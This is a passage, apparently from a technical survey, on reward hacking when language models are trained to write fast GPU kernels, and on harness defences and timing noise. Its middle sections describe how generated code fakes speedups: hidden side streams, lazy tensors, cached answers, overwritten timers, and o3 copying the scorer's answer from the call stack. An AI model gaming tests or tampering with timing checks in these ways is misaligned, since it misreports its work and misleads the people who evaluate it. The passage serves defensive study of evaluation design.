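With a 20% chance of a twofold speedup, the expected reward is 0.4 for an honest attempt, 1 for a copy of the reference and 1.2 for an attempt with a fallback. The fallback makes it safe to try a difficult kernel, but it also gives a kernel that never works the same reward as a copy. It isn't triggered when a kernel runs and returns wrong numbers, because no error occurs.

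If the harness reliably gives copies and fallbacks a score of zero, writing a real kernel has a higher expected score as long as it has any chance of success. However, this only encourages the model to write a kernel for the easiest part of the task.

### Lazy optimisation

Liu and colleagues use the term *lazy optimisation* for a kernel that is correct and actually runs, but replaces such a trivial part of the computation that it brings no meaningful speedup. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time.

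The possible gain depends on which operation the model replaces. Suppose a task consists of a convolution that takes 9 milliseconds and a ReLU that takes 1. Even if a new kernel cut the ReLU's time to zero, the speedup would be only 10/9, about 1.11. Making the convolution twice as fast would give 10/5.5, about 1.82. But PyTorch's convolution comes from cuDNN, a library that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years, so an attempt to beat it will probably fail. By the q·s calculation, replacing the ReLU is often the better choice.

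Kevin's stronger model also fused simple operations such as ReLU and left the convolution in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues count this as reward hacking and gave such programs no reward. Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from reward hacking, since the kernel does real work and the program may be slightly faster.

Lazy optimisation is easy to miss in fast_1, which counts even the smallest gain. As Liu and colleagues trained their model, fast_1 rose steadily, but the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. Similarly, 30.6% of AutoTriton's kernels for operator sequences counted towards fast_1, but only 9.2% reached a speedup of 1.2.

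Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which makes the updates drift. They discarded answers for which these probabilities differed too much. Training became steadier, but the share of kernels with a speedup above 1.2 still stopped rising at the same level, so they examined the reward next.

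Their remedy starts with a profiler, a tool that records how long each operation takes on the GPU. From its output they compute the share of GPU time that goes to kernels the model wrote:

profiling ratio = time in generated kernels / total GPU time

They then add this ratio to the reward of every correct program:

reward = 1 + speedup + profiling ratio

The speedup counts up to 3, and an incorrect program still earns 0. Suppose a lazy program has a speedup of 1.05 and a ratio near 0, while another fuses most of the operations and has a speedup of 1.3 and a ratio of 0.86. The old reward would give them 2.05 and 2.3, and the new one gives them 2.05 and 3.16, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 1.11.

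Lazy answers could still dominate the training data through sheer numbers, so Liu and colleagues also reject many of them. An answer stays in the data with probability

P(keep) = (profiling ratio − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Answers with a ratio below 0.3 are always discarded, those at 0.35 have a 50% chance of being kept, and those at 0.4 or above are always kept. A hard cutoff at 0.3 worked better than no profiling, but not as well as this gradual cutoff.

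The two changes substantially raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2×. On operator sequences, the 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% in its final version, although that rise reflects the whole training method, not only the profiling terms. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%, close to Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 26.7% and GPT-5 at 28.6%.

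The profiling ratio favours slow kernels, because they take up a larger share of the running time than fast ones. In the convolution example, a ReLU kernel that takes 1 millisecond has a ratio of 0.1, and the program's reward is 2.1. If the kernel took 9 milliseconds, the program would run at little more than half the baseline's speed, but the ratio would rise to 0.5 and the reward would fall only to 2.06. Worse, the rejection rule would keep the slow version and drop the fast one.

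Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents this, since the ratio can never exceed 1. Some algebra shows how far that holds. If the baseline takes time B, the generated kernels take g and the remaining library calls take L, then for speedups below the cap

reward = 1 + B/(L + g) + g/(L + g) = 1 + (B + g)/(L + g)

If the library calls alone take less time than the whole baseline (L < B), the reward falls as g grows, so slowing a kernel down does not increase it. For a lazy program, however, L is nearly equal to B, so the reward hardly depends on g. The formula therefore mostly discourages deliberately slow kernels and adds little reward for making a trivial kernel fast.

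### Weak baselines

A large speedup can also come from an inefficient reference, as in the diagonal-matrix task that Lange and colleagues excluded. The task turns a vector A into a diagonal matrix and multiplies it by a matrix B. A diagonal matrix is zero off the diagonal, so the multiplication only scales each row of B by one number, but the PyTorch reference builds the full matrix and runs an ordinary matrix multiplication. If A has N entries and B is N×M, the reference does about N²·M multiplications, while scaling the rows takes N·M. When N and M are both 1000, that is a billion multiplications instead of a million.

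CUDA-L1's program scales the rows directly, and Li and colleagues measured a 64x speedup. The program is correct for every input, and anyone using the reference would benefit from the change, so this isn't reward hacking in any useful sense. But a PyTorch user could get most of the gain by rewriting one line, without a custom kernel. The speedup therefore mostly reflects how inefficient the reference is, and gives little indication of how well the model writes GPU code.

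Removing waste is still a useful skill, since real programs contain plenty of it. It becomes a problem when a benchmark presents it as kernel optimisation, or when one easy task produces a much larger reward than a difficult kernel could. Tehrani and colleagues removed KernelBench problems that a program could solve by filling in a constant, doing nothing or dropping redundant operations. Another option is to keep such tasks but fix their reference implementations, so that the model still has to recognise the efficient method but earns no huge speedup for it.

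PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, fuses operations automatically, so it provides a stronger baseline without anyone rewriting each task by hand. On operator sequences, 49.2% of the kernels from Liu and colleagues' larger model matched or beat plain PyTorch, but only 23.5% matched or beat compiled PyTorch. The share with a speedup of at least 1.2 fell from 25.6% over plain PyTorch to 1.9% over compiled PyTorch, and GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. A user could therefore have got most of these larger gains by calling the compiler. A compiled baseline also makes lazy optimisation less rewarding, because a small saving over plain PyTorch is rarely enough to beat it.

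However, some baselines remain weak even after compilation. CUDA-L1's largest speedup on a single operation was 65.8× over plain PyTorch and still 59.7× over compiled PyTorch.

### What a ban on library calls forbids

To stop copying and lazy optimisation, some groups forbid all library calls. Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to programs with any PyTorch functional operators. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic check that looks for real calls to Triton kernels and flags PyTorch modules. A language model then judges whether the kernels do what the task requires. These checks catch an identity kernel that copies the result of PyTorch's matrix multiplication, which a record of kernel launches alone would miss.

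A ban also excludes good programs. One of Liu and colleagues' examples of successful fusion spends 86% of its GPU time in kernels that the model wrote, but leaves the convolution to cuDNN. The model had tried to write convolutions in Triton during training and could not match the library. Liu and colleagues count the program as an improvement, while Kevin's format check would give it zero. A ban is reasonable for teaching a model to write convolutions, but it can penalise the best available program when the aim is speed.

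The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. In Woo and colleagues' tests, AutoTriton solved 94% of the operator-sequence tasks within ten attempts when only the output counted, but 1% under the stricter check. Liu and colleagues, who require only that some Triton kernel runs, found 30.6% of the same model's kernels correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Much of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from programs that leave the main operation to a library, though the evaluations differ in other ways. General-purpose models also write such programs. The score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 81% to 15% under the stricter check, so training on kernel rewards cannot be the only cause.

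Bans on particular words are even less precise. Kevin's rule against "try" and "except" stops fallbacks, but it also forbids ordinary error handling. If its check for "pass" is a plain text search, a good kernel would receive no reward if a comment mentioned the network's "forward pass". Word bans can also miss library calls. A search for torch.nn would not find the @ operator, which performs matrix multiplication in PyTorch without naming any library.

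A graded reward is an alternative to a ban. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, have a language model score each program from 1 to 5 on four criteria: signs of hacking, engineering technique, how many of the operations it optimises and whether it follows the instructions. They rescale the total to a rubric score between −0.5 and 0.5 and use it to adjust the reward for correct programs, up to a maximum:

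reward = (speedup + 0.3) × (1 + λ · rubric score)

The constant λ sets the weight of the judge's score, and a clear case of hacking still earns zero. A program that replaces only a ReLU would score poorly on the number of operations optimised, so it would earn less than a broader rewrite with the same speedup. A program may call cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, and fuse the next operation into that call, which a ban on such calls would forbid. But because the judge rewards advanced techniques as well as results, a program that looks sophisticated can earn more than a plainer, equally fast one.

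## How generated code makes itself look faster

A correct program with a real kernel can still earn the wrong reward if the harness records the wrong running time. The program can raise its measured speedup without computing anything faster by making its own recorded time too short or the baseline's too long. Many of the known tricks work because the harness may stop the clock after a GPU job has started but before it has finished.

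### How a harness times GPU work

A PyTorch program runs on the CPU and sends work to the GPU. To launch a kernel, the CPU adds a request to a queue called a stream and immediately continues to the next line of code. A launch takes microseconds, however long the kernel runs. This lets the CPU prepare more work while the GPU is busy, but it also means a function can return its output matrix before the GPU has written any numbers into it.

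This makes a simple stopwatch on the CPU unreliable. Suppose the PyTorch baseline and a generated program both need 10 milliseconds of GPU time. The harness times the baseline correctly, but for the generated program it stops the clock when the function returns, after the 0.05 milliseconds that Python took to launch the work. The recorded speedup is

10 / 0.05 = 200

although the two programs are equally fast.

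KernelBench avoids this mistake with CUDA events, markers that the CPU places in a stream and that the GPU stamps with the time when it reaches them. The harness takes five steps:

1. It places a start event in the main stream.
2. It calls the generated program, which launches its kernels.
3. It places an end event in the main stream.
4. It synchronises, which means that the CPU waits until the GPU has finished all its work.
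5. It subtracts the start time from the end time.

The GPU processes each stream in order, so it finishes every kernel that the program launched on the main stream before it reaches the end event. The wait in step 4 only ensures that both timestamps exist when the harness reads them.

A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Concurrent kernel timing with cudaEvents*, warns that timing a kernel with CUDA events can be wrong by an order of magnitude when kernels on other streams run in the same interval. The recorded time is then too long because the kernel shares the GPU. A generated program can also use streams to make the recorded time too short.

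### Work on an untimed stream

A program can create extra streams, and the GPU can work on several at the same time. Early in the training of CUDA-L1, generated programs began to put their computation on new streams, while KernelBench's two timing events stayed in the main one. The main stream was then almost empty, so the GPU reached the end event immediately. In step 4, the harness still waited for the real work to finish, but the GPU had already recorded the end time. The output was complete when the harness compared it with the reference, so the program also passed the correctness check.

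Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of the 250 generated programs, and it produced a false overall speedup of 18×. They then fixed the timer and trained the final system, which averaged 3.12×. If the 18× is an ordinary average and the other 168 programs averaged about 3×, the 82 programs with the exploit must have averaged nearly 50×.

The fix makes the main stream wait for all the program's other streams to finish before it records the end event, so ten milliseconds of work on a side stream adds ten milliseconds to the recorded time. This works only if the harness has a complete list of streams. Compiled CUDA code can create a stream without registering it with PyTorch, and a harness that tracks only PyTorch's streams would miss it.

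A more general fix is to synchronise the whole GPU before recording the end event, since that covers every stream. Synchronising adds a little CPU time to each measurement, which could distort the result for a kernel that runs for a few microseconds but hardly matters for one that runs for several milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions to SOL-ExecBench for reward hacking of some kind. They also saw programs hand their work to background Python threads, which can evade even a full synchronisation because it only waits for work that the CPU has already launched. If such a thread launches its kernel after the end event, the measured time leaves that kernel out. SOL-ExecBench therefore counts active threads and bans extra streams altogether.

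The ban on multiple streams also rules out a legitimate optimisation, running independent kernels side by side. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that submissions may be unable to reproduce everything in a baseline built with PyTorch's compiler. They accept this because the heavy kernels in their benchmark usually gain little from multiple streams.

One submission used a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernel launches once and then replays them with very little CPU work. PyTorch records the graph on its own hidden stream, but the submission did not pass that stream to a kernel written with a different library. The kernel ran during the recording and filled the output with the right answer, but it never became part of the graph. Each timed replay did nothing and left the correct output in place.

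A human programmer could easily make the same mistake, and the code alone doesn't show whether the model intended it. A harness can catch it either way by changing the input before a timed run and checking the output afterwards, because an empty replay leaves the old answer in place.

### Tensors that compute later

A program can also return an object that only looks like a finished result. Python lets a program define its own type of PyTorch tensor, and Li and colleagues give an example called LazyMatmul. When the harness runs the program to multiply two matrices, the program returns a LazyMatmul object that stores the inputs and the shape of the answer but has not multiplied anything, so the timer records only the creation of the object. The multiplication happens later, when the untimed correctness check reads the values to compare them with the reference.

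GitHub users noticed the problem, and Li and colleagues responded by adding five checks that the harness runs on the output before it stops the clock. The output must be a tensor, have PyTorch's standard type, be on the right device, have memory allocated to it, and have a valid memory address.

The published code for the second check compares the *name* of the type with "Tensor" or "Parameter", so a lazy type named "Tensor" would pass. If it also reserved an empty block of memory, it would pass the other checks too. SOL-ExecBench compares the type itself, so renaming the type would not work. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, also requires real tensors with the expected structure before it accepts a time or an output, so the concern extends beyond NVIDIA's chips.

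A program can allocate an ordinary tensor with real storage, launch the computation on a side stream and return the tensor before the GPU has filled it. The harness therefore has to both check the output's type and wait for all the work that produces it to finish.

### Cached results

A harness usually makes all its timed calls with the same input. A program can exploit this by storing its first answer and returning it on every later call. Code generated during CUDA-L1's training kept a dictionary of results and looked them up by the input's memory address.

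Suppose the first call takes 10 milliseconds and each lookup takes 0.05. Over 100 timed calls, the average is

(10 + 99 × 0.05) / 100 ≈ 0.15 milliseconds

which is a speedup of about 67 over a 10-millisecond baseline. KernelBench's warm-up runs make the exploit more profitable, since the program can do the real computation before timing starts. The timed runs then contain only lookups, and the speedup rises to 200.

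The cached answer is correct throughout the timing loop because the input never changes. The correctness tests use a new input each time, so the code should fail them whenever a new input has the same address as an earlier one and gets the earlier answer. Li and colleagues found that it usually did fail, but in a few cases the earlier answer was within the tolerance of the correct one.

*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a cached entry in a public GPU programming contest. The task was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a batch of matrices on an NVIDIA B200. The cached entry took 1.203 milliseconds and briefly ranked on the leaderboard. The fastest version that stored nothing between calls took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The entry the contest accepted after the cached one was gone took 39.976 milliseconds.

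SOL-ExecBench copies the input to a new address before every timed run, so a program can't use the address to look up a result it stored earlier. It also overwrites 256 megabytes of GPU memory, which clears the chip's cache of recently used data. But the copied input has the same values, so a program could still recognise it from a few entries, or return the stored answer for any input of the right shape.

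*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) shows how one repair leads to the next exploit. In its experiments, one language model attacks a harness and another repairs it, in alternating rounds. In one case, the attacker's code returned correct answers during the initial correctness tests, then returned matrices of zeros, which take little time to produce, once timing began. The other model then made the harness check the output of every timed call. The attacker's next version computed the answer once and reused it, which passed the new check because every timed call used the same input. It also ran tiny GPU operations to satisfy a rule about the number of kernel launches.

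The next repair gave every warm-up and timed call a new input, with the same sequence for the candidate and the reference. Each input took up about 8 gigabytes, so the harness had to create and discard them one at a time. Three further attacks failed, and the harness counted as robust under the procedure. A separate evaluation with Opus, a model from Anthropic, still found an exploit, a program that did the computation on the CPU and ran only trivial operations on the GPU. The harness took its times from a GPU profiler, which does not count CPU work, so the program looked very fast. Timing the whole call would have included that work.

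If a harness times a series of calls as one block, a program can postpone the work and process all the inputs in a single launch, even when the inputs differ. This may be faster than processing them one by one. Timing each call separately, and checking its output before the next one starts, prevents this.

### Overwritten timing functions

Generated Python code often runs in the same process as the harness, and Python lets any code replace a function in a module that both of them use. One line can replace PyTorch's synchronise function with one that does nothing, or the system clock with one that returns a constant. The harness then calls the replacement instead of the original. If the harness uses a CPU clock, removing the synchronisation is enough to make it record 0.05 milliseconds of launch time instead of 10 milliseconds of work. If it uses CUDA events, the generated code can replace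 the function that calculates the elapsed time with one that returns any value.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 exploits from public reports about KernelBench. Eleven target the timing and correctness code rather than the task itself, for example by replacing timing functions.

*RL Reward Hacking*, a page by Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, reports the same behaviour in OpenAI's gpt-oss. While learning to write matrix multiplication code, the model edited the timing function to report that no time had passed. Unsloth's remedy is to run each generated function without access to the harness's global variables, which protects a timer stored in one of them. But the function can still import a shared module, and changing that module affects the whole process. Unsloth also checks imports, but only for libraries outside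 Python's standard library, and Python's clock functions are in the standard library.

Tam and colleagues inspect the source code before they compile it. They reject programs that alter timing functions, start background threads or processes, or leave timed work on an unsynchronised stream. This check takes few resources and catches obvious attempts, but it works only if the source is readable. Lin and colleagues received submissions that contained compiled machine code disguised as ordinary text, which the program loaded as it ran.

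In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a program that tampered with the timer and copied the scorer's answer. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel for a prefix sum, a list of running totals. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. The program searched the call stack, Python's record of the functions currently running and their variables, until it found that answer, then returned it instead of computing the sum.

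The program also disabled synchronisation as soon as the scorer loaded it, so the scorer could not wait for the GPU to finish and measure the real time. According to its comments, if the program found no stored answer, it would restore synchronisation, run a real kernel, wait for it to finish and disable synchronisation again. It could therefore also give correct answers outside the scorer, and someone trying it might notice nothing wrong. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, which suggests that o3 had not simply misunderstood the task.

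In another case, o3 returned a fake tensor with the right shape but only one element of memory, and redefined equality so that every comparison with it succeeded. The code ran in about 0 milliseconds. The fake tensor would have passed Li and colleagues' storage check, since it had some memory, but probably not their check of the type's name.

SOL-ExecBench checks critical functions before and after a run, but this isn't fully reliable. A program that can switch synchronisation on and off, as the prefix-sum program does, can also restore the original function just before the check. Keeping reused GPU memory occupied stops the Sakana exploit, which relied on an answer left there, but it doesn't stop code from searching the call stack and reading the answer from the scorer's variables. Running the candidate before the reference stops both exploits.

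Tampering can also slow the baseline down. Some PyTorch settings apply to the whole process, such as the one that enables TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication. If the candidate switches TF32 off and the harness then runs the reference, the reference may take longer than it should. If it takes 20 milliseconds instead of 10, the measured speedup doubles, even though the candidate's own time is correct. Tam and colleagues restore the required settings before they time the reference and reject programs that change them. SOL-ExecBench also prevents this by obtaining its reference times separately from the submission.

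### Timing from another process

Most of these exploits need access to the process that measures the run time. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does the timing in a separate program. Its 31 tasks come from real changes to AI software such as PyTorch and vLLM, a program that serves language models to users. The harness inserts the generated kernel into that software and runs a complete language model with it. The timing program sends requests to the model and measures how long the first token takes to arrive and how long each later one takes.

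This clock stops when the model's response arrives. Work that a kernel moves to a side stream or background thread either delays the response or leaves the model using unfinished numbers, which makes its answers worse. A lazy tensor has to compute its values as soon as the next layer needs them. Cached results soon become wrong because the inputs keep changing as the model generates text. The kernel also cannot overwrite the timing function, which runs in a process it cannot access.

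Huang and colleagues base these claims on the benchmark's design, and their argument is convincing for the exploits they list. It assumes, however, that the operating system keeps the processes apart. If both processes run with the same permissions and share files, generated code might still be able to alter the recorded results.

The bigger drawback is that speeding up a single kernel may barely shorten a whole request. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the request's time, making it twice as fast raises the overall speed by about 2.6%. Repeated runs in this benchmark differed by about 1% on average, so a smaller improvement could be indistinguishable from noise. Huang and colleagues count a task as successful if the model runs at 98% or more of the speed it reaches with the human-written kernel and also passes the accuracy tests. That is a sensible test of whether a kernel is usable, but a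 reward based on it would barely distinguish a good kernel from an excellent one. Running a whole language model to score each program would also take a lot of compute during training.

A parent process can time a single kernel running in a child process. The parent sends a new input, starts its own clock and stops it when it has received the complete output. This measurement covers work on every stream and thread, but it also includes data transfer time, which can be longer than the kernel takes to run.

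### The physical lower bound

Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, report that physically impossible scores got past the verifier in live GPU competitions, where the evaluation code was public. A simple calculation can expose scores like these without any knowledge of the exploit. A GPU can do only so many operations per second and move only so much data, so every computation has a minimum time:

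minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two because the GPU can calculate and move data at the same time. In its KernelBench v0.1 announcement, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format, on an NVIDIA H100.

Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations, because each of the 4096² entries in the result needs about 4096 multiplications and as many additions. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least about 0.138 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per entry, that is about 100 megabytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The multiplication therefore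 takes at least the longer of these two times, about 0.14 milliseconds. If a harness recorded 0.05 milliseconds, the GPU could not have done all the work in the timed interval.

The estimated minimum runtime assumes perfect use of the chip and no launch overhead, so real kernels take longer. The lab advises a closer look even at a kernel that only just reaches this minimum. Comparing runtimes with the minimum can also expose hacks that don't involve the timer. For example, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged, moved no data and would probably have fallen below the minimum.

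Lin and colleagues calculate such bounds automatically from the PyTorch reference for each task in SOL-ExecBench. If a program beats its bound, they check the program for reward hacking and the bound for errors. Their software uses the matrices' shapes but not their contents, so it can overestimate the work required. In the diagonal-matrix task, for example, scaling the rows of a 4096×4096 matrix takes as little as 0.02 milliseconds on the H100, so the row-scaling program would seem impossibly fast against a bound based on the full multiplication. Small inputs can cause a similar false alarm if they are still in the chip's fast cache from the previous run, which is another reason to clear the cache.

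The bound catches only false times that are physically impossible. If the minimum is 0.14 milliseconds and the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, any false speedup up to about 71× passes. A program could score 10× undetected by doing a tenth of its work on the main stream and hiding the rest, or by overwriting the timer to report 1 millisecond. The check is much stricter when the baseline is already efficient. With a baseline of 0.2 milliseconds, the largest speedup that passes is about 1.4×.

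A check against the minimum possible runtime also misses some cached results. To apply ReLU, a GPU has to read a matrix and write one of the same size. Copying a stored answer moves the same amount of data, so it takes about as long as the best possible kernel. The check would catch a copied result for the matrix multiplication, because the copy would take about 0.02 milliseconds, well below the minimum. It can't detect a slowed baseline, because the candidate's own time is accurate.

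The Stanford lab says new exploits have kept appearing after it patched the known ones, and they are often harder to detect. It recommends reading the code of any program with a high score, even after the automatic checks. This should catch many of the large false speedups that the bound allows, but a program with a false gain of 20% would not stand out enough for anyone to read its code.

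## Timing noise and accidental speedups

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Much of this variation cancels over many runs, but some of it shows up as a speedup, and a reward based on speed then goes up even though the program is no faster.

The first run of a GPU kernel is usually slow because the software still has to load or compile code, and in later runs the data is often already in a fast cache. Processors change their clock speed as they heat up and cool down. On a shared machine, other jobs compete for memory and processor time, and the operating system can pause a program to run something else. A harness that always timed the reference first, on a GPU that had not been warmed up, would make every candidate look slightly faster than it is.

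In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) measured how much timing noise can distort speedups. They used Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool, to time 500 pairs of identical programs, so every speedup should have been 1. The mean was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91.

Later papers repeat the last figure less precisely. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *COFFE* that two measurements of the same code can differ by as much as 1.91×. That figure describes the most extreme pairs, about one in 20, and is not the maximum. The description of the original test omits the machine, its load and how long the programs ran, so the figure is a poor guide to the noise in any other harness. Peng and colleagues found far less noise on their own machine. They ran each solution 12 times, dropped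 the highest and lowest readings, and measured a standard deviation of 2.4% to 5.7% of the mean, depending on the benchmark.

Shypula and colleagues found timing errors in CodeNet, an archive of programming contest submissions, where two identical programs for the same problem had recorded times that differed by a factor of 2.44. The team wanted to train models on pairs of programs in which a programmer's later version ran more than 10% faster. With CodeNet's times, some of these speedups would have been noise, and the model would have learned edits that don't make programs faster. The team therefore timed all the programs again in a simulator.

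### Two ways that noise becomes a speedup

Suppose two identical programs each take 10 milliseconds, and the harness records either 8 or 12 for each, with equal probability. The four possible combinations give speedups of 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.67, with a mean of 1.04. The mean is above 1 even though the runtime errors are symmetric, because 1.5 is further above 1 than 0.67 is below it.

A general formula follows if each recorded time is the true time t multiplied by a random factor, e^X for the reference and e^Y for the candidate. X and Y are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a σ of 0.05 means noise of about 5%. The measured speedup is

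t·e^X / (t·e^Y) = e^(X − Y)

The difference X − Y is also normal, with variance 2σ². For a normal variable Z with mean 0 and variance v, the mean of e^Z is e^(v/2), so

mean speedup = exp(2σ²/2) = exp(σ²)

With 5% timing noise, the mean speedup ratio is 1.0025, which hardly matters, but with 20% noise it is 1.04. Averaging more ratios only brings the result closer to exp(σ²), so it does not remove the bias. The median ratio is 1, so it avoids this bias.

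The formula explains only part of the mean of 1.12 that Shypula and colleagues measured. Their standard deviation of 0.36 implies a σ of about 0.22, for which the formula predicts a mean of 1.05. With 500 pairs, the gap is too large to be chance. The harness may have always run the "fast" copy second, with a warm cache. Real timing errors may also not be log-normal.

The other bias comes from choosing the best result. Suppose a model writes 16 kernels that are all equally fast, and the harness measures each speedup with 5% log-normal noise. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the apparent winner gains about

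exp(0.05 × 1.77) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, although no kernel is faster than any other. With 64 kernels the false gain is about 12%. With as much noise as in the 500 identical pairs, the best of 16 would show a speedup of about 1.7. Using medians does not remove this bias, because it comes from the selection. The remedy is to time the winner again and keep only the new result, since luck in the first measurement does not carry over to the second.

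A search that skips this step keeps the lucky score, so in evolutionary search a kernel that is really 5% faster may fail to replace one that measured 9% faster by luck. CUDA-L1 also uses old scores during training. It puts two earlier kernels and their scores in each prompt, choosing high-scoring kernels more often, and asks the model to analyse why the better one is faster. If the two scores differ only by luck, the model is asked to explain a speed difference that does not exist.

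GRPO can turn a few percent of timing noise into a full-strength update because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally fast kernels receive rewards of 1.05, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.97. The mean is 1.00 and the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the advantages are about +1.6, 0, −0.6 and −1.0. These are almost the same as in the earlier invented group, where the rewards were 2.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Chambon and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, partly to give a single timing fluctuation less weight.

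Such updates partly cancel over time, unless some programs have noisier runtimes than others. With separate noise levels for the reference and the candidate, the mean speedup becomes

exp((σ_ref² + σ_cand²) / 2)

If the reference's runtime has 5% noise and the candidate's has 30%, the candidate scores about 1.05 even though their median runtimes are the same. A reward based on mean ratios would therefore slightly but consistently favour programs with erratic runtimes, and training could in principle reinforce whatever makes them erratic.

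Noise matters much less for a benchmark's overall score. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a repository benchmark, compares each speedup with the one a human expert achieved. Its total score varied by less than 0.5% over three runs because errors on separate tasks largely cancel. Reinforcement learning, however, scores one program at a time, so each measurement must be reliable. Agreement between runs also cannot rule out a bias that affects all of them equally.

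### Short tests and busy machines

In July 2026, Chambon and colleagues, a group led from Meta, published a study of how to make running time a usable reward. They trained three models to solve competitive programming problems in Python: Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion, and Meta's CWM with 32 billion. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the main training runs lasted 10,000 updates.

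The metric p_τ (p-tau) counts a solution only if it is correct and ranks within the fastest τ percent of correct human solutions to the same problem. The harness ranks the solution's time against the human times on each speed test, averages those ranks and compares the result with the human averages. If a problem has 200 correct human solutions, a solution must rank among roughly the fastest 60 to count at p_30. At p_100, only correctness matters. After ordinary training for correctness, the smallest model scored 43.5% at p_100, 18.0% at p_50 and 7.7% at p_30, so most of its correct solutions were slower than the typical human one.

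The problems come from DeepMind's Code Contests collection, whose tests check correctness and mostly use small inputs. On the problems that Chambon and colleagues eventually used for training, these original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% finished within 0.463 seconds. Times this short are vulnerable to delays that do not depend on the program, as their noise model makes clear:

recorded time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error

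Suppose one solution takes 80 milliseconds and another takes 40. If the operating system delays the faster one by 50 milliseconds, its measured time is 90 milliseconds and it appears slower. With an input that takes 50 times as long, the true times are 4 seconds and 2 seconds, and the same delay only reduces the measured speedup from 2 to 1.95. A delay of this size is realistic. The team found a constant offset of 53 milliseconds between old and new measurements from their own timing service, although this was not random noise and they could correct for it.

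The researchers therefore made longer tests. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate large inputs. The researchers drew 15 tests from each program and kept those on which human solutions gave the same answer. After cleaning, 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems remained. They then kept only problems on which the running times of correct human solutions had a spread of at least 0.3 relative to the typical time. At most 3.8% of problems qualified with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the new ones. This left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

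The longer tests made even a simple speed reward more useful. With them, a reward for lower average runtime raised the smallest model's p_30 score from 7.7% to about 11%. Training for correctness alone on the same tests reached 9.3%, so about half of that gain did not require a speed reward. The 0.6-point gain with the original tests may be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a single training run is about ±1.1 points.

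The choice of machine for running the tests also matters. The simplest choice is to run them on the machines that are training the model, where they compete with the language model for processor time. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged solutions this way, their percentile ranks against a fixed list of human times moved by 41.2 points on average. A shift of that size could move a solution from the 30th percentile to about the 71st.

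Some of that movement may be a general slowdown, because the human times stayed the same while the training machines were busy. A simple correction could fix the problem if a general slowdown were the only cause, but when the team tried to predict times on isolated machines from 36,660 of these local measurements, their fits did worse than always guessing the average.

Moving the timing to a separate cluster isolated each run, but conditions there still drifted as the load and software changed. Correcting for this drift with a scale factor and a constant offset raised the rank correlation between old and new measurements of the same code from 0.54 to 0.96. With the chosen ranking method, a solution's score moved by about 3 percentile points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average. That is precise enough to tell a good algorithm from a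 bad one, but not to rank two solutions of nearly equal speed.

To limit the effect of the remaining noise, the researchers also discarded answers more than 30 updates old, since the timing conditions might have changed in the meantime. They used larger training batches to average the errors over more answers, which improved p_30 scores by up to 60% in relative terms. They compared different time limits and reward formulas only after putting these measures in place.

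### CUDA-L1's measurement protocol

GPU kernels often finish within milliseconds, and benchmarks usually fix the size of their inputs, so a harness has to reduce noise mainly by repeating the measurement. Li and colleagues saw large differences between timings of identical code on their A100 GPUs. Their protocol for CUDA-L1 has seven steps:

1. Each evaluation has a GPU to itself. This removes interference from other jobs, which made timings much noisier even when the shared GPU seemed to have plenty of spare capacity.
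2. Each round runs both the reference and the candidate, in random order. Slow changes in temperature or clock speed affect both programs, so they largely cancel in the ratio. The random order stops one program from always benefiting from a warm cache.
3. The rounds continue for 30 minutes, which reduces independent random errors. In the invented task, a round takes 14 milliseconds, so there is time for nearly 130,000 rounds. Such errors shrink with the square root of the number of rounds, so noise of 5% per round falls to about 0.014%.
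4. The harness divides the rounds into seven buckets and averages the speedups in each. If the variance between these averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the evaluation. This removes measurements during which conditions changed.
5. The median of the seven averages becomes the score, so one or two bad buckets have little effect.
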